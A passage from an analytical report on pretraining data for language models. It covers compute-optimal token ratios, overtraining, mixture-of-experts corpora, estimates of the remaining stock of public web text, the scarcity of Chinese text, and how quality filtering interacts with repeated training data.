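The best ratio is not always 20. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it differs between studies with different corpora and training methods. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text lowered the ratio, so stricter filtering could reduce the amount of text a developer needs. But Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that their rule overestimates the best model size at high compute, which would raise the best ratio. The formula also assumes that every token is new to the model, and repeated text follows different scaling laws.

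### Why developers go beyond the rule

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, so halving the model's size halves that compute. The developer can make up for the lost quality by training the smaller model on more text.

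By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. That is 2.6 times as much data as Chinchilla used. Training the smaller model would take 30 percent more compute, but it would use less compute in total once users had put about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. A billion users would reach that total with 2,500 tokens each, which is a few pages of text.

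This is called overtraining, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives running costs as the reason for it. The smaller the model, the more extra text and compute it needs to match a larger one. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 30 trillion tokens and five times Chinchilla's training compute to match its performance, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount of text would be enough.

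Developers of very small models train them on more data than is compute-optimal, because the models have to fit on a phone or a cheap chip. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose smallest member, with 0.9 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens. That is about 5,600 tokens per parameter, or 280 times the compute-optimal ratio.

### Models that use only part of themselves

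All the calculations so far assume a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Most of the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now mixtures of experts. Much of the model is divided into separate blocks of parameters called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

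In a mixture-of-experts model, training compute depends on the active parameters, while the capacity to store patterns also depends on the total. The formula has only one *N*, so it is unclear which count to use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its two models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is 21 tokens per total parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, but about 670 per active parameter. The match with the total is probably a coincidence, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law only to dense models.

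Comparing compute avoids the choice. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the rule, a dense model with that budget should have 284 billion parameters and train on 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used almost six times as much text. Some of the difference may be deliberate overtraining, but the model's design also makes training on more text practical, because each token takes little compute to process.

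Developers have good reason to keep using this design. According to jianyuh's *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), the makers of Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, found that adding experts lowers the loss even when compute stays the same. Earlier research found that the benefit faded as models grew, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that that research held the number of training tokens fixed and so may have understated the gain.

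### What developers have reported

The table compares models from 2020 to 2026. DeepSeek-V3's token count comes from Kili Technology, a company that sells training data services, and MT-NLG's figures come from Hoffmann and colleagues. All other figures come from the developers' reports.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
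| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | All | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | All | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | All | 0.27 trillion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | All | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| Olmo 3, larger version | 2025 | 32 billion | All | 5.5 trillion | 170 |
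| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 2,800 |

Training token counts have risen more than a hundredfold since GPT-3, but they correlate much more closely with the year than with model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than five times as large as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but was trained on only 3 percent more tokens. DeepSeek describes a single corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens for the two models, so it seems to have trained each on nearly all the data it had. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is about a third the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro but was trained on a third more tokens.

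Premise 2 is therefore sound advice about compute, but it doesn't accurately describe how developers choose their token counts. They appear to assemble the largest corpus they consider good enough and train models of every size on it. This practice is a stronger reason than Premise 2 to expect developers to keep reusing the same text, because it doesn't depend on models growing.

The figures are not perfectly comparable. Developers divide text into tokens differently, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports that its 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion by the other methods it examined. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts images as well as text, with one token in eight coming from material that combines the two. Its description of how DeepSeek merged the data also implies that its 45 trillion tokens include some repeated documents. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 are easier to compare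 because the company divided text in nearly the same way for both, and the token count more than doubled from V3 to V4.

*DeepSeek-V4* also reports that DeepSeek built the new corpus "on top of the pre-training data of DeepSeek-V3". DeepSeek added more text in other languages and more long documents such as scientific papers, and filtered out pages that programs had generated in bulk. This is direct support for premise 4 from a commercial developer, which the European disclosures don't provide. The paper doesn't report how much of the old text survived the filters. Even if DeepSeek kept all 14.8 trillion tokens and repeated none of them, they would make up less than half of the new corpus.

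### Did pretraining stop growing?

The strongest evidence against premise 1 comes from OpenAI's 2025 models. Before then, each main GPT release had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-4.5, a very large model released that February, disappointed many users. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that summer, took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the hundredfold trend would have required about 10²⁷ operations.

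Developers had meanwhile found a cheaper way to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that succeeded. The model learns from its own output and the scores, so this stage needs tasks rather than web pages. If developers spent most of their additional compute on reinforcement learning, they could keep improving their models for years with the corpus they already had. They would still use the old text, but premises 1 and 2 would no longer give them a reason to add to it.

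Transformer's article attributes the pause largely to temporary causes. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied about half of them for three months. The company also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Reinforcement learning offered large gains at first because so little compute had gone into it. By late 2025 it was using nearly as much compute as pretraining, and Epoch AI's researchers doubted that it could keep growing at the same rate for much more than another year. They expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, though You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ operations before 2027.

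Open-weight models grew in 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.7 times the total parameters of Kimi K2 and 3.2 times the active ones. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the model's technical report, notes that open models had stayed near a trillion parameters while their developers expanded reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot AI increased both model size and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 2.4 times the size of DeepSeek-V3. These companies may be catching up with sizes that American developers reached earlier, so their growth shows that larger pretraining runs still benefit them, but it doesn't show that the largest runs anywhere are getting larger.

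Evidence about the leading American models is limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameter counts of their current models secret, and the token ranges in the European summaries are too broad to show growth. OpenAI has not said publicly whether GPT-6 Astra resumed the growth that Epoch AI expected. Premise 1 is plausible for these companies because they have been adding so much computing capacity, but it is unconfirmed.

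Reinforcement learning may even increase the demand for pretraining text. Models trained this way often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the training itself requires them to generate huge numbers of attempts. Both increase the compute spent running a model relative to pretraining it, which favors training smaller models on more data. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is consistent with this. DeepSeek designed it to be cheap to run on long agentic tasks, and reports that before post-training it roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and programming. The company also changed the design and improved the data, so the extra training tokens explain only part of this result.

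The amount of text the next round of growth would take depends heavily on the ratio of tokens to parameters that developers choose. With 10²⁷ operations, a dense model that follows the Chinchilla rule would have 2.9 trillion parameters and train on 58 trillion tokens, not far above what DeepSeek already uses with less than a hundredth of the compute. With the same 10²⁷ operations, a mixture of experts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters would need about 335 trillion tokens, which is more than the roughly 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the entire usable stock of public human text.

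## How much public text exists

Nobody can count the web's text directly, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from a few rough quantities. They compared the estimate with the growth of training corpora to forecast whether developers will run short of text. They published the first forecast in 2022 and revised it heavily in 2024.

### Three sizes of web

The total varies with how much of the web one includes. The 2024 version estimates three stocks:

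| Stock | What it includes | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Pages in the archive | 130 trillion tokens | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | Pages that search engines list | 510 trillion tokens | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web | Indexed pages plus text that search engines can't reach | 3,100 trillion tokens | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

These totals cover all languages, before any filtering. To estimate the size of the indexed web, the researchers inferred the number of pages in Google's index from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in one of every thousand documents in a large sample of the web. If Google reports 250 million results for that word, its index should hold about 250 billion pages. The researchers repeated this with 100 words, from common to rare, using RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, as their sample. The median estimate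 was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure is higher, at 510 trillion, because the researchers gave each quantity a range, drew random values from the ranges many times, and took the median result instead of multiplying their best guesses. The difference probably comes from the range for bytes per token, which runs from 2 to 5 and so has a midpoint of 3.5, not 4. Fewer bytes per token means more tokens in the same text. The same multiplication gives 511 trillion with 3.5 bytes per token and 7,150 bytes per page, the midpoint of the range for page length.

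To estimate how much text is on the whole web, the researchers start with how much people write. Using statistics from the major platforms, they estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assume that the average user wrote as much in earlier years, scale the total to the number of internet users in each year, and add up the years. The result includes text on private platforms, so it is an upper bound, and a developer could not collect all of it. The researchers also convert images and video into text equivalents, at about 30 tokens for each image or second of video, which gives 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. Adding these would not change the order of magnitude of the whole-web estimate.

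### From raw text to usable text

Much of the indexed web is not worth training on. Based on earlier filtering experiments, the researchers are 95 percent confident that developers can train on between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without a significant loss in performance.

They then adjust the estimate upward, because a model can learn more from a text by training on it several times. In the experiments they cite, the maximum benefit of repetition was equivalent to having a corpus 3 to 15 times as large. They lower the upper limit to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

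As a rough calculation, if a fifth of the indexed web is usable, about 100 trillion tokens remain. If training on them repeatedly multiplies their value by three to five, they are equivalent to 300 to 500 trillion tokens of fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues call this adjusted total the effective stock and estimate it at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

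Most of the effective stock therefore comes from counting the same text more than once. A corpus of 100 trillion different tokens would contain nearly all the usable text on the indexed web, so a developer who wanted to train on 300 trillion tokens would have to repeat it about three times.

### When corpora would reach the limit

Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections of demand for training data. The first extends the historical trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year (95 percent interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0). The largest in 2024 typically had around 10 trillion tokens, so if the trend continued, the largest datasets would pass 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade.

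The second projection starts from the compute developers will be able to afford and converts it into tokens with the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter. It follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows, because chip production, electricity and money limit the growth of compute. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight.

"Will we run out of data?" gives an 80 percent probability that training corpora will reach the size of the effective stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. It projects that the stock will have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by then, and that training a compute-optimal model on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is fifty times the size of a 10²⁷-operation training run, which Epoch AI's Josh You did not expect before 2027.

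Overtraining would exhaust the stock sooner. A developer who uses five times as many tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens for the same compute, and the model is smaller by the same factor. Models would then use the full stock in 2027, with about 6 × 10²⁷ operations. The researchers consider fivefold overtraining reasonable based on a simple model of a developer's profits, in which demand rises when a language model gets better or cheaper. Other assumptions about demand lead to almost no overtraining, or to hundredfold overtraining. According to the summary by Villalobos and colleagues, hundredfold overtraining would have exhausted the stock in 2025. No developer is known to have trained on close to 300 trillion tokens that year, so overtraining probably did not reach that level.

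### Why the 2022 forecast was too early

The 2022 version predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024, according to the later summary. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gives that version's cutoff as 2026, so 2024 may have been a central estimate and 2026 an outer limit.

In 2022, the researchers assumed that a high-quality corpus would be roughly half web pages and half curated works such as books and scientific papers. Because curated works are scarce, they estimated a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

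Two findings led the researchers to revise the estimate. Carefully filtered web text trained better models than curated collections did, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. Experiments also showed that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the effective stock by a further factor of two to five. The estimate rose from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in two years mainly because developers had learned to use more of the web, not because the web had grown. Further advances in filtering or training could change the estimate again.

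### The weakest inputs

Errors in the estimated stock have little effect on the forecast date. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock twice as large lasts only about ten months longer, and one ten times as large lasts about two years and seven months longer. The forecast can therefore give a fairly narrow range of dates even though the stock is uncertain by a factor of ten.

Google's index is a questionable proxy for the web because Google chooses what to put in it. The company leaves out many pages it has crawled, and Villalobos and colleagues found that the index had not grown consistently over the past decade. Google may keep the index to a manageable size by dropping the least useful pages, in which case its size would be a poor measure of how much text exists. Google's search result counts are also unreliable. For the same words, the counts it supplies to programs, which the researchers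 used, were about twice as high as those on its website.

The index may also underrepresent some languages. About 45 percent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet puts English at about 20 percent of web content. If the observatory is right, the true stock of text could be up to 2.25 times as large. That would postpone exhaustion by less than a year, and most of the extra text would be in languages other than English.

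The evidence on how fast the web is growing is contradictory. The number of internet users was rising by 2 to 4 percent a year and Wikipedia's page count by 2.6 percent, while internet traffic grew 24 percent in 2016, largely because people were consuming more. Between 2 and 16 percent of links break each year. The researchers estimated that the total amount of text grows by 0 to 10 percent a year.

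New addresses in Common Crawl's snapshots offer a rough check. The June 2026 snapshot had 479 million and the August snapshot had 700 million, according to Common Crawl (2026). At that pace, the archive would gain 6 to 8 billion addresses a year, or about 8 to 11 percent of the 75 billion distinct addresses it held when Villalobos and colleagues wrote. However, a new address need not contain new text, and the crawler's operators decide how many new addresses it visits. Some of the growth also comes from AI. A 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues, cited by the Pew Research Center, attributed 35 percent of new web material to AI.

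Even a large error in the estimated growth rate would matter little. If the stock grew by 20 percent a year for a decade instead of 10 percent, it would end up 2.4 times as large as it would have at the lower rate, which is enough to cover one more year of growth in demand.

The quality range bears most directly on how much new text developers have left, and open corpora suggest that its upper half is too high. English accounts for about 58 trillion of Common Crawl's estimated 130 trillion tokens, if its share of text matches its share of pages. The range implies that between 6 and 23 trillion of those are usable. The *Olmo 3* developers had 8.14 trillion tokens of general web text before selecting for quality, and Penedo and colleagues had 4 trillion left after removing near-copies across all the snapshots.

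Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the stock is counted. The raw total counts every address as a separate page, so it includes many copies of the same article. It also counts menus and footers as plain text, but extraction programs remove them. If the usable share is 10 percent rather than 20, the indexed web contains about 50 trillion distinct usable tokens. A developer could get more by loosening the filters, but the quality would drop somewhat.

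### The forecast in December 2026

No newer estimate of the stock of public text appears to have replaced the one from 2024. The AI Index Report for 2026, as described in Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, still gives 2026 to 2032 as the period when the stock could run out, and Silicon Canals still uses 300 trillion tokens as its size.

The evidence on demand is better. At the forecast growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, training sets would grow from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 58 trillion in 2026. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has one of the largest published token counts, trained on 45 trillion, including images and some repeated documents, which is slightly below the forecast. Growth from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to that total was only about 1.7-fold a year, well short of the forecast rate.

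A corpus of 45 trillion tokens at the end of 2026 would reach 300 trillion in early 2029 at the faster growth rate and in mid-2030 at the slower one. Both dates are within the published range but later than the median. The companies with the most compute don't disclose their exact token counts, so the largest corpora may already be closer to the limit.

New text should run short before all the text has been used. If the indexed web has 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, a corpus growing at the same rates would reach that size in late 2027 or mid-2028. Any further growth would have to come from repeating text or adding other kinds of data. If there are only 50 trillion, the largest corpora are already near that size, although they also contain code, images and documents from outside the web.

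Public text would still accumulate after that, but slowly. If the indexed web grows by 5 percent a year and a fifth of the new text is usable, developers gain about 5 trillion tokens a year. DeepSeek increased its token count by 18 trillion between V3 and V4-Pro, and by another 12 trillion for V4.1-Flash. A developer who had used everything could still add new pages to each corpus, but it would grow by about 5 percent a year instead of more than doubling. Silicon Canals similarly interprets the forecast as diminishing novelty rather than a hard deadline.

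Paying people to write more would not close the gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers could still make progress with a fixed corpus by training larger models on it. The researchers estimate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal scaling. It would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute and could sustain progress, at a declining rate, for another three to six years before the gains ran out.

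### What practitioners say

People in the industry often blur the difference between a shortage of text and its exhaustion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the phrase "peak data" in a 2024 talk. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a January 2026 article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, reports him saying in a keynote that developers have nearly mined out the internet and that scale alone will not take models to the next level of intelligence. This claim concerns diminishing returns as much as the amount of text. In the same article, Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University argues that models have already covered most public web data and that further collection mainly adds duplicates and reworked text.

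Elon Musk, who founded xAI, went further in early 2025. According to TRT World, he said that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" during the previous year, and that synthetic data was the only way to supplement it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the published figures. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were a small part of the estimated stock, and the largest disclosed token count has tripled since. The claim is more plausible for books, scientific papers and reference works, because they are far scarcer than web pages.

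Sebastian Borgeaud of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, spoke in December 2025 of a data-limited regime. In such a regime, the supply of data constrains how developers plan their training, even if they have not used every page. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects a "data wall" by the end of the decade, according to The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026).

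Other practitioners see text as one of several constraints. An attendee's notes from a 2025 question session with Google's Gemini team, published by gdymind, describe pretraining as a zero-sum game among types of data. If adding medical text leaves less room for text in other languages, then model capacity or compute must be scarce as well as text. The notes also record a question about running out of data, and the answer mentioned work on automating filtering.

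In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10 percent, Villalobos and colleagues report. They expect developers to overcome the bottleneck through synthetic data, other types of data and more efficient learning. Scaling could therefore continue even if public human text runs out as forecast. People disagree mainly about how well the substitutes will work.

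### The shortage of Chinese text

Text in Chinese is already scarce. The Next Web reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, compared with 49 percent for English. According to HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), 4.3 percent of websites were in Chinese in 2013, and Chinese users make up nearly a fifth of internet users.

The 1.3 percent figure exaggerates the shortage because W3Techs, the company that produced it, counts websites by language regardless of how much text each one holds. *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* (王 and 智, 2024) reports that Chinese accounts for 4.8 percent of the data in Common Crawl. If the same share held for the indexed web, it would contain about 24 trillion tokens of Chinese text, of which 2.4 to 10 trillion would be usable. A developer who wanted a third of a 33-trillion-token corpus to be in Chinese would need 11 trillion tokens,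 more than even the high estimate of usable text without repetition. The calculation is rough and may miss Chinese sites that Google and Common Crawl cover poorly.

Much of what Chinese people write online is on closed platforms. The Next Web notes that WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers. The consultancy Sinolytics points out that their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, can train on material from their own networks, which leaves small startups at a disadvantage. Official sources are also publishing less. China's highest court posted 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, according to HotAir.

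The Chinese government has responded by building its own datasets. In June 2026, the National Data Administration announced a plan to create validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the authorities to digitize historical archives and scientific literature as well. Some publishers are resisting. The Next Web reports that Huaxia Publishing House printed a notice in a new translation forbidding the use of the book for AI training.

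Official totals can make the supply of text look larger than it is. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) cites a government count of more than 35,000 high-quality datasets with over 400 petabytes of data. If all of that were text, it would come to about 100,000 trillion tokens, more than thirty times the estimate for the whole web, so most of it must be something else. TMTPost's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026) reports that the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, released in September 2026, has only 120 gigabytes. At 2 to 5 bytes per token, that is 24 to 60 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on.

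Chinese developers have nevertheless built some of the largest disclosed corpora, because they also train on English and other languages. A lack of Chinese text therefore limits the Chinese share of a corpus more than its total size. To raise that share, developers have to repeat the same pages, get text that is not on the open web, or translate pages from other languages. 王 and 智 add that machine translation can make up part of the shortfall.

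## How much of the text is good enough to train on

Estimates of how much usable text remains depend on what developers count as good text, and they have no agreed definition. In practice, they call text "high quality" if training on it lowers a model's error on new text or raises its test scores. To compare two versions of a corpus, researchers train two identical small models, one on each version, and see which does better.

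How much web text is good enough to train on depends on the test used to judge the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes selecting web pages by their similarity to a test's questions. A model trained on pages that resembled the MMLU exam questions scored 53 percent on MMLU. Another model was trained on pages that resembled WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It scored 28 percent on MMLU, little better than guessing among four options, but did slightly better than the first model on WinoGrande.

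The same study compared three good general-purpose filters and found that only 19 percent of the pages in their top tenths were common to all three. Two of the filters shared just 32 percent of their top pages, yet models trained on their selections scored nearly the same. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites research in which filtering improved test scores without lowering the error on supposedly high-quality text.

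### How quality filters work

The simplest filters are hand-written rules. Penedo and colleagues chose theirs by comparing a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length. They settled on three new rules. A page fails if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 percent. C4's stricter punctuation rule removed around 30 percent by itself.

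Rules catch menus and keyword lists but can't distinguish a clear explanation from a dull one, so developers train a small classifier to do that. In *DataComp-LM*, the project behind the DCLM corpus, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained one on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, drawn from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages. The classifier learns which words and pairs of adjacent words are typical of each half, then scores every page in the corpus. A page that explains how to prune an apple tree should score higher than one that lists garden centers. The developers kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages.

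The choice of examples used to train the classifier matters a great deal. Li and colleagues compared models by their average score on 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with the examples Li and colleagues chose, and 35.7 with Wikipedia pages as the good examples. Models of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, which its makers filtered with rules alone, scored 36.9, so a classifier that looked for encyclopedic prose did no better than rules. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text.

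A large language model can also score pages directly, but running one over trillions of tokens would be very expensive. Penedo and colleagues therefore had Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of only 460,000 pages, on a scale of 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and ran it over all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. They kept pages that scored 3 or more and called the result FineWeb-Edu.

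More elaborate filtering methods are not always better. In smaller tests by Li and colleagues, rules alone scored 27.5. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful scored 28.6, and the word-pair classifier scored 30.2. Keeping the pages with the most prominent incoming links scored 26.1, worse than the rules alone.

### What the filtering experiments found

RefinedWeb, released in 2023, consists entirely of filtered web pages. When Li and colleagues trained identical models on four open corpora, the model trained on RefinedWeb scored higher than those trained on RedPajama and Dolma, which both include curated sources such as Wikipedia.

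The researchers then made curated sources a third of the training mix. This raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest was C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest was DCLM-Baseline, their own strictly filtered web corpus. Curated text seems to help mainly when the web text is poorly filtered, although the models had only 1.4 billion parameters and the tests covered little mathematics or programming.

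DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens, selected from a fixed pool of 240 trillion that held all the text in Common Crawl from before 2023. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline, with some added code and mathematics, scored 64 percent on MMLU. It scored 6.6 percentage points higher than the best earlier model with open training data and used 40 percent less compute.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* gives a cleaner measure of the classifier's contribution, because it compares filtered and unfiltered versions of the same rule-cleaned pool. After 1.4 trillion tokens of training, the MMLU score was 63.1 percent with filtered text and 54.6 percent with unfiltered text. The average over ten tests differed less, at 64.8 percent with filtering and 63.3 percent without, and scores for common sense and trivia hardly changed.

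Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of the full FineWeb raised the scores of 1.7-billion-parameter models from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a test of school science questions. However, models trained on the full FineWeb were better at predicting ordinary web pages and Reddit posts.

More open corpora came out in 2025. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes about 2 trillion tokens of permissively licensed text in several languages. Essential-Web has 24 trillion tokens of web text. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes more than 3 trillion tokens taken entirely from PDF files. The table compares several projects by how much of their starting material they kept.

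| Corpus | Starting pool | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | 240 trillion tokens of raw text in all languages | 3.8 trillion | 1.6% |
| FineWeb (2024) | 36 trillion tokens of English after basic filtering | 15 trillion | 42% |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser version (2024) | 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb | 5.4 trillion | 36% |
| FineWeb-Edu, stricter version (2024) | 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb | 1.3 trillion | 9% |
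| *Olmo 3* web text (2025) | 9.7 billion documents after removal of copies | 3.15 billion | 32% |
| FinePDFs, English part (2025) | 583 million documents | 207 million | 36% |

The shares differ so much partly because they are measured against different pools of text. Mohri and colleagues applied the DCLM filters to a small random sample of the same raw pool. Keeping only English left 28 percent of the tokens, the complete set of rules left 13 percent, and the full process left 2.1 percent. Most of what DCLM-Baseline leaves out is therefore text in other languages, copies and obvious junk. The text that remains is about 7 percent of the English text and about 16 percent of the text that passed the rules.

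The usable share also depends on the quality threshold. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes the stricter version of FineWeb-Edu as having "very high" educational content and the looser version as having "high" educational content. The stricter version keeps 9 percent of the FineWeb dataset, and the looser one is four times as large, at 36 percent. These shares nearly match the range of 10 to 40 percent that Villalobos and colleagues used to estimate the stock of usable text.

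Very little good English web text is left unused by the stricter standards. Strict filters select between 1 and 4 trillion tokens, and any developer with Common Crawl's archive can already reproduce those selections. DeepSeek trained its latest models on 32 to 45 trillion tokens, so it must have accepted lower-scoring pages, repeated text or drawn on other sources. The unused text in the archive is mostly text that a strict filter would rank lower, and whether that text is worth using depends on how long the developer intends to train.

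### Strict filters and long training runs

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this trade-off with models that match images to captions. It compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the best tenth of them. After each model had processed 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the one trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the one trained on the unfiltered set scored higher. By then the first model had processed each filtered pair about 35 times and had little more to learn from it, whereas the second had processed each unfiltered pair fewer than four times.

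The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose a developer wants to train on 40 trillion tokens and has a strictly filtered corpus of 4 trillion. The model would have to pass over it ten times. A formula fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, which Lovelace and colleagues examine, estimates how many new tokens the repeated ones are worth:

value = *U* × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15.4))]

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first. When *U* is 4 trillion and *R* is 9, the value is about 31 trillion. The table compares the strict corpus with two looser selections from the same archive, for training runs of 40 trillion and 400 trillion tokens.

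| Unique tokens | Passes in a 40-trillion-token run | Value in new tokens | Passes in a 400-trillion-token run | Value in new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion (strict) | 10 | 31 trillion | 100 | 66 trillion |
| 10 trillion (looser) | 4 | 37 trillion | 40 | 152 trillion |
| 40 trillion (very loose) | 1 | 40 trillion | 10 | 313 trillion |

The formula doesn't account for differences in quality, so the developer has to weigh those separately. For the shorter training run, the strict corpus is the better choice if each of its tokens is worth at least 1.3 times as much as an average token in the very loose one. For the longer run, each would have to be worth almost five times as much, and probably more, because Lovelace and colleagues found that the formula underestimates the harm from heavy repetition.

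In experiments with small language models (fewer than a billion parameters), longer training favored less strict selection of pages. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed selected pages with ordinary web text and measured the models' prediction error, or loss. The top 5 percent of pages gave the lowest loss in short runs, but the top 10 percent did better after about 5 billion training tokens. After 30 billion, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 percent and 2.80 with the top 1 percent, which the model had repeated far more often.

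Even without repetition, larger training runs appear to benefit from looser filters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports curves, fitted to many small runs, in which the best share to keep rises from 3 percent at 10²⁰ operations to 30 percent at 10²³. The study gives the share, in percent, as

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

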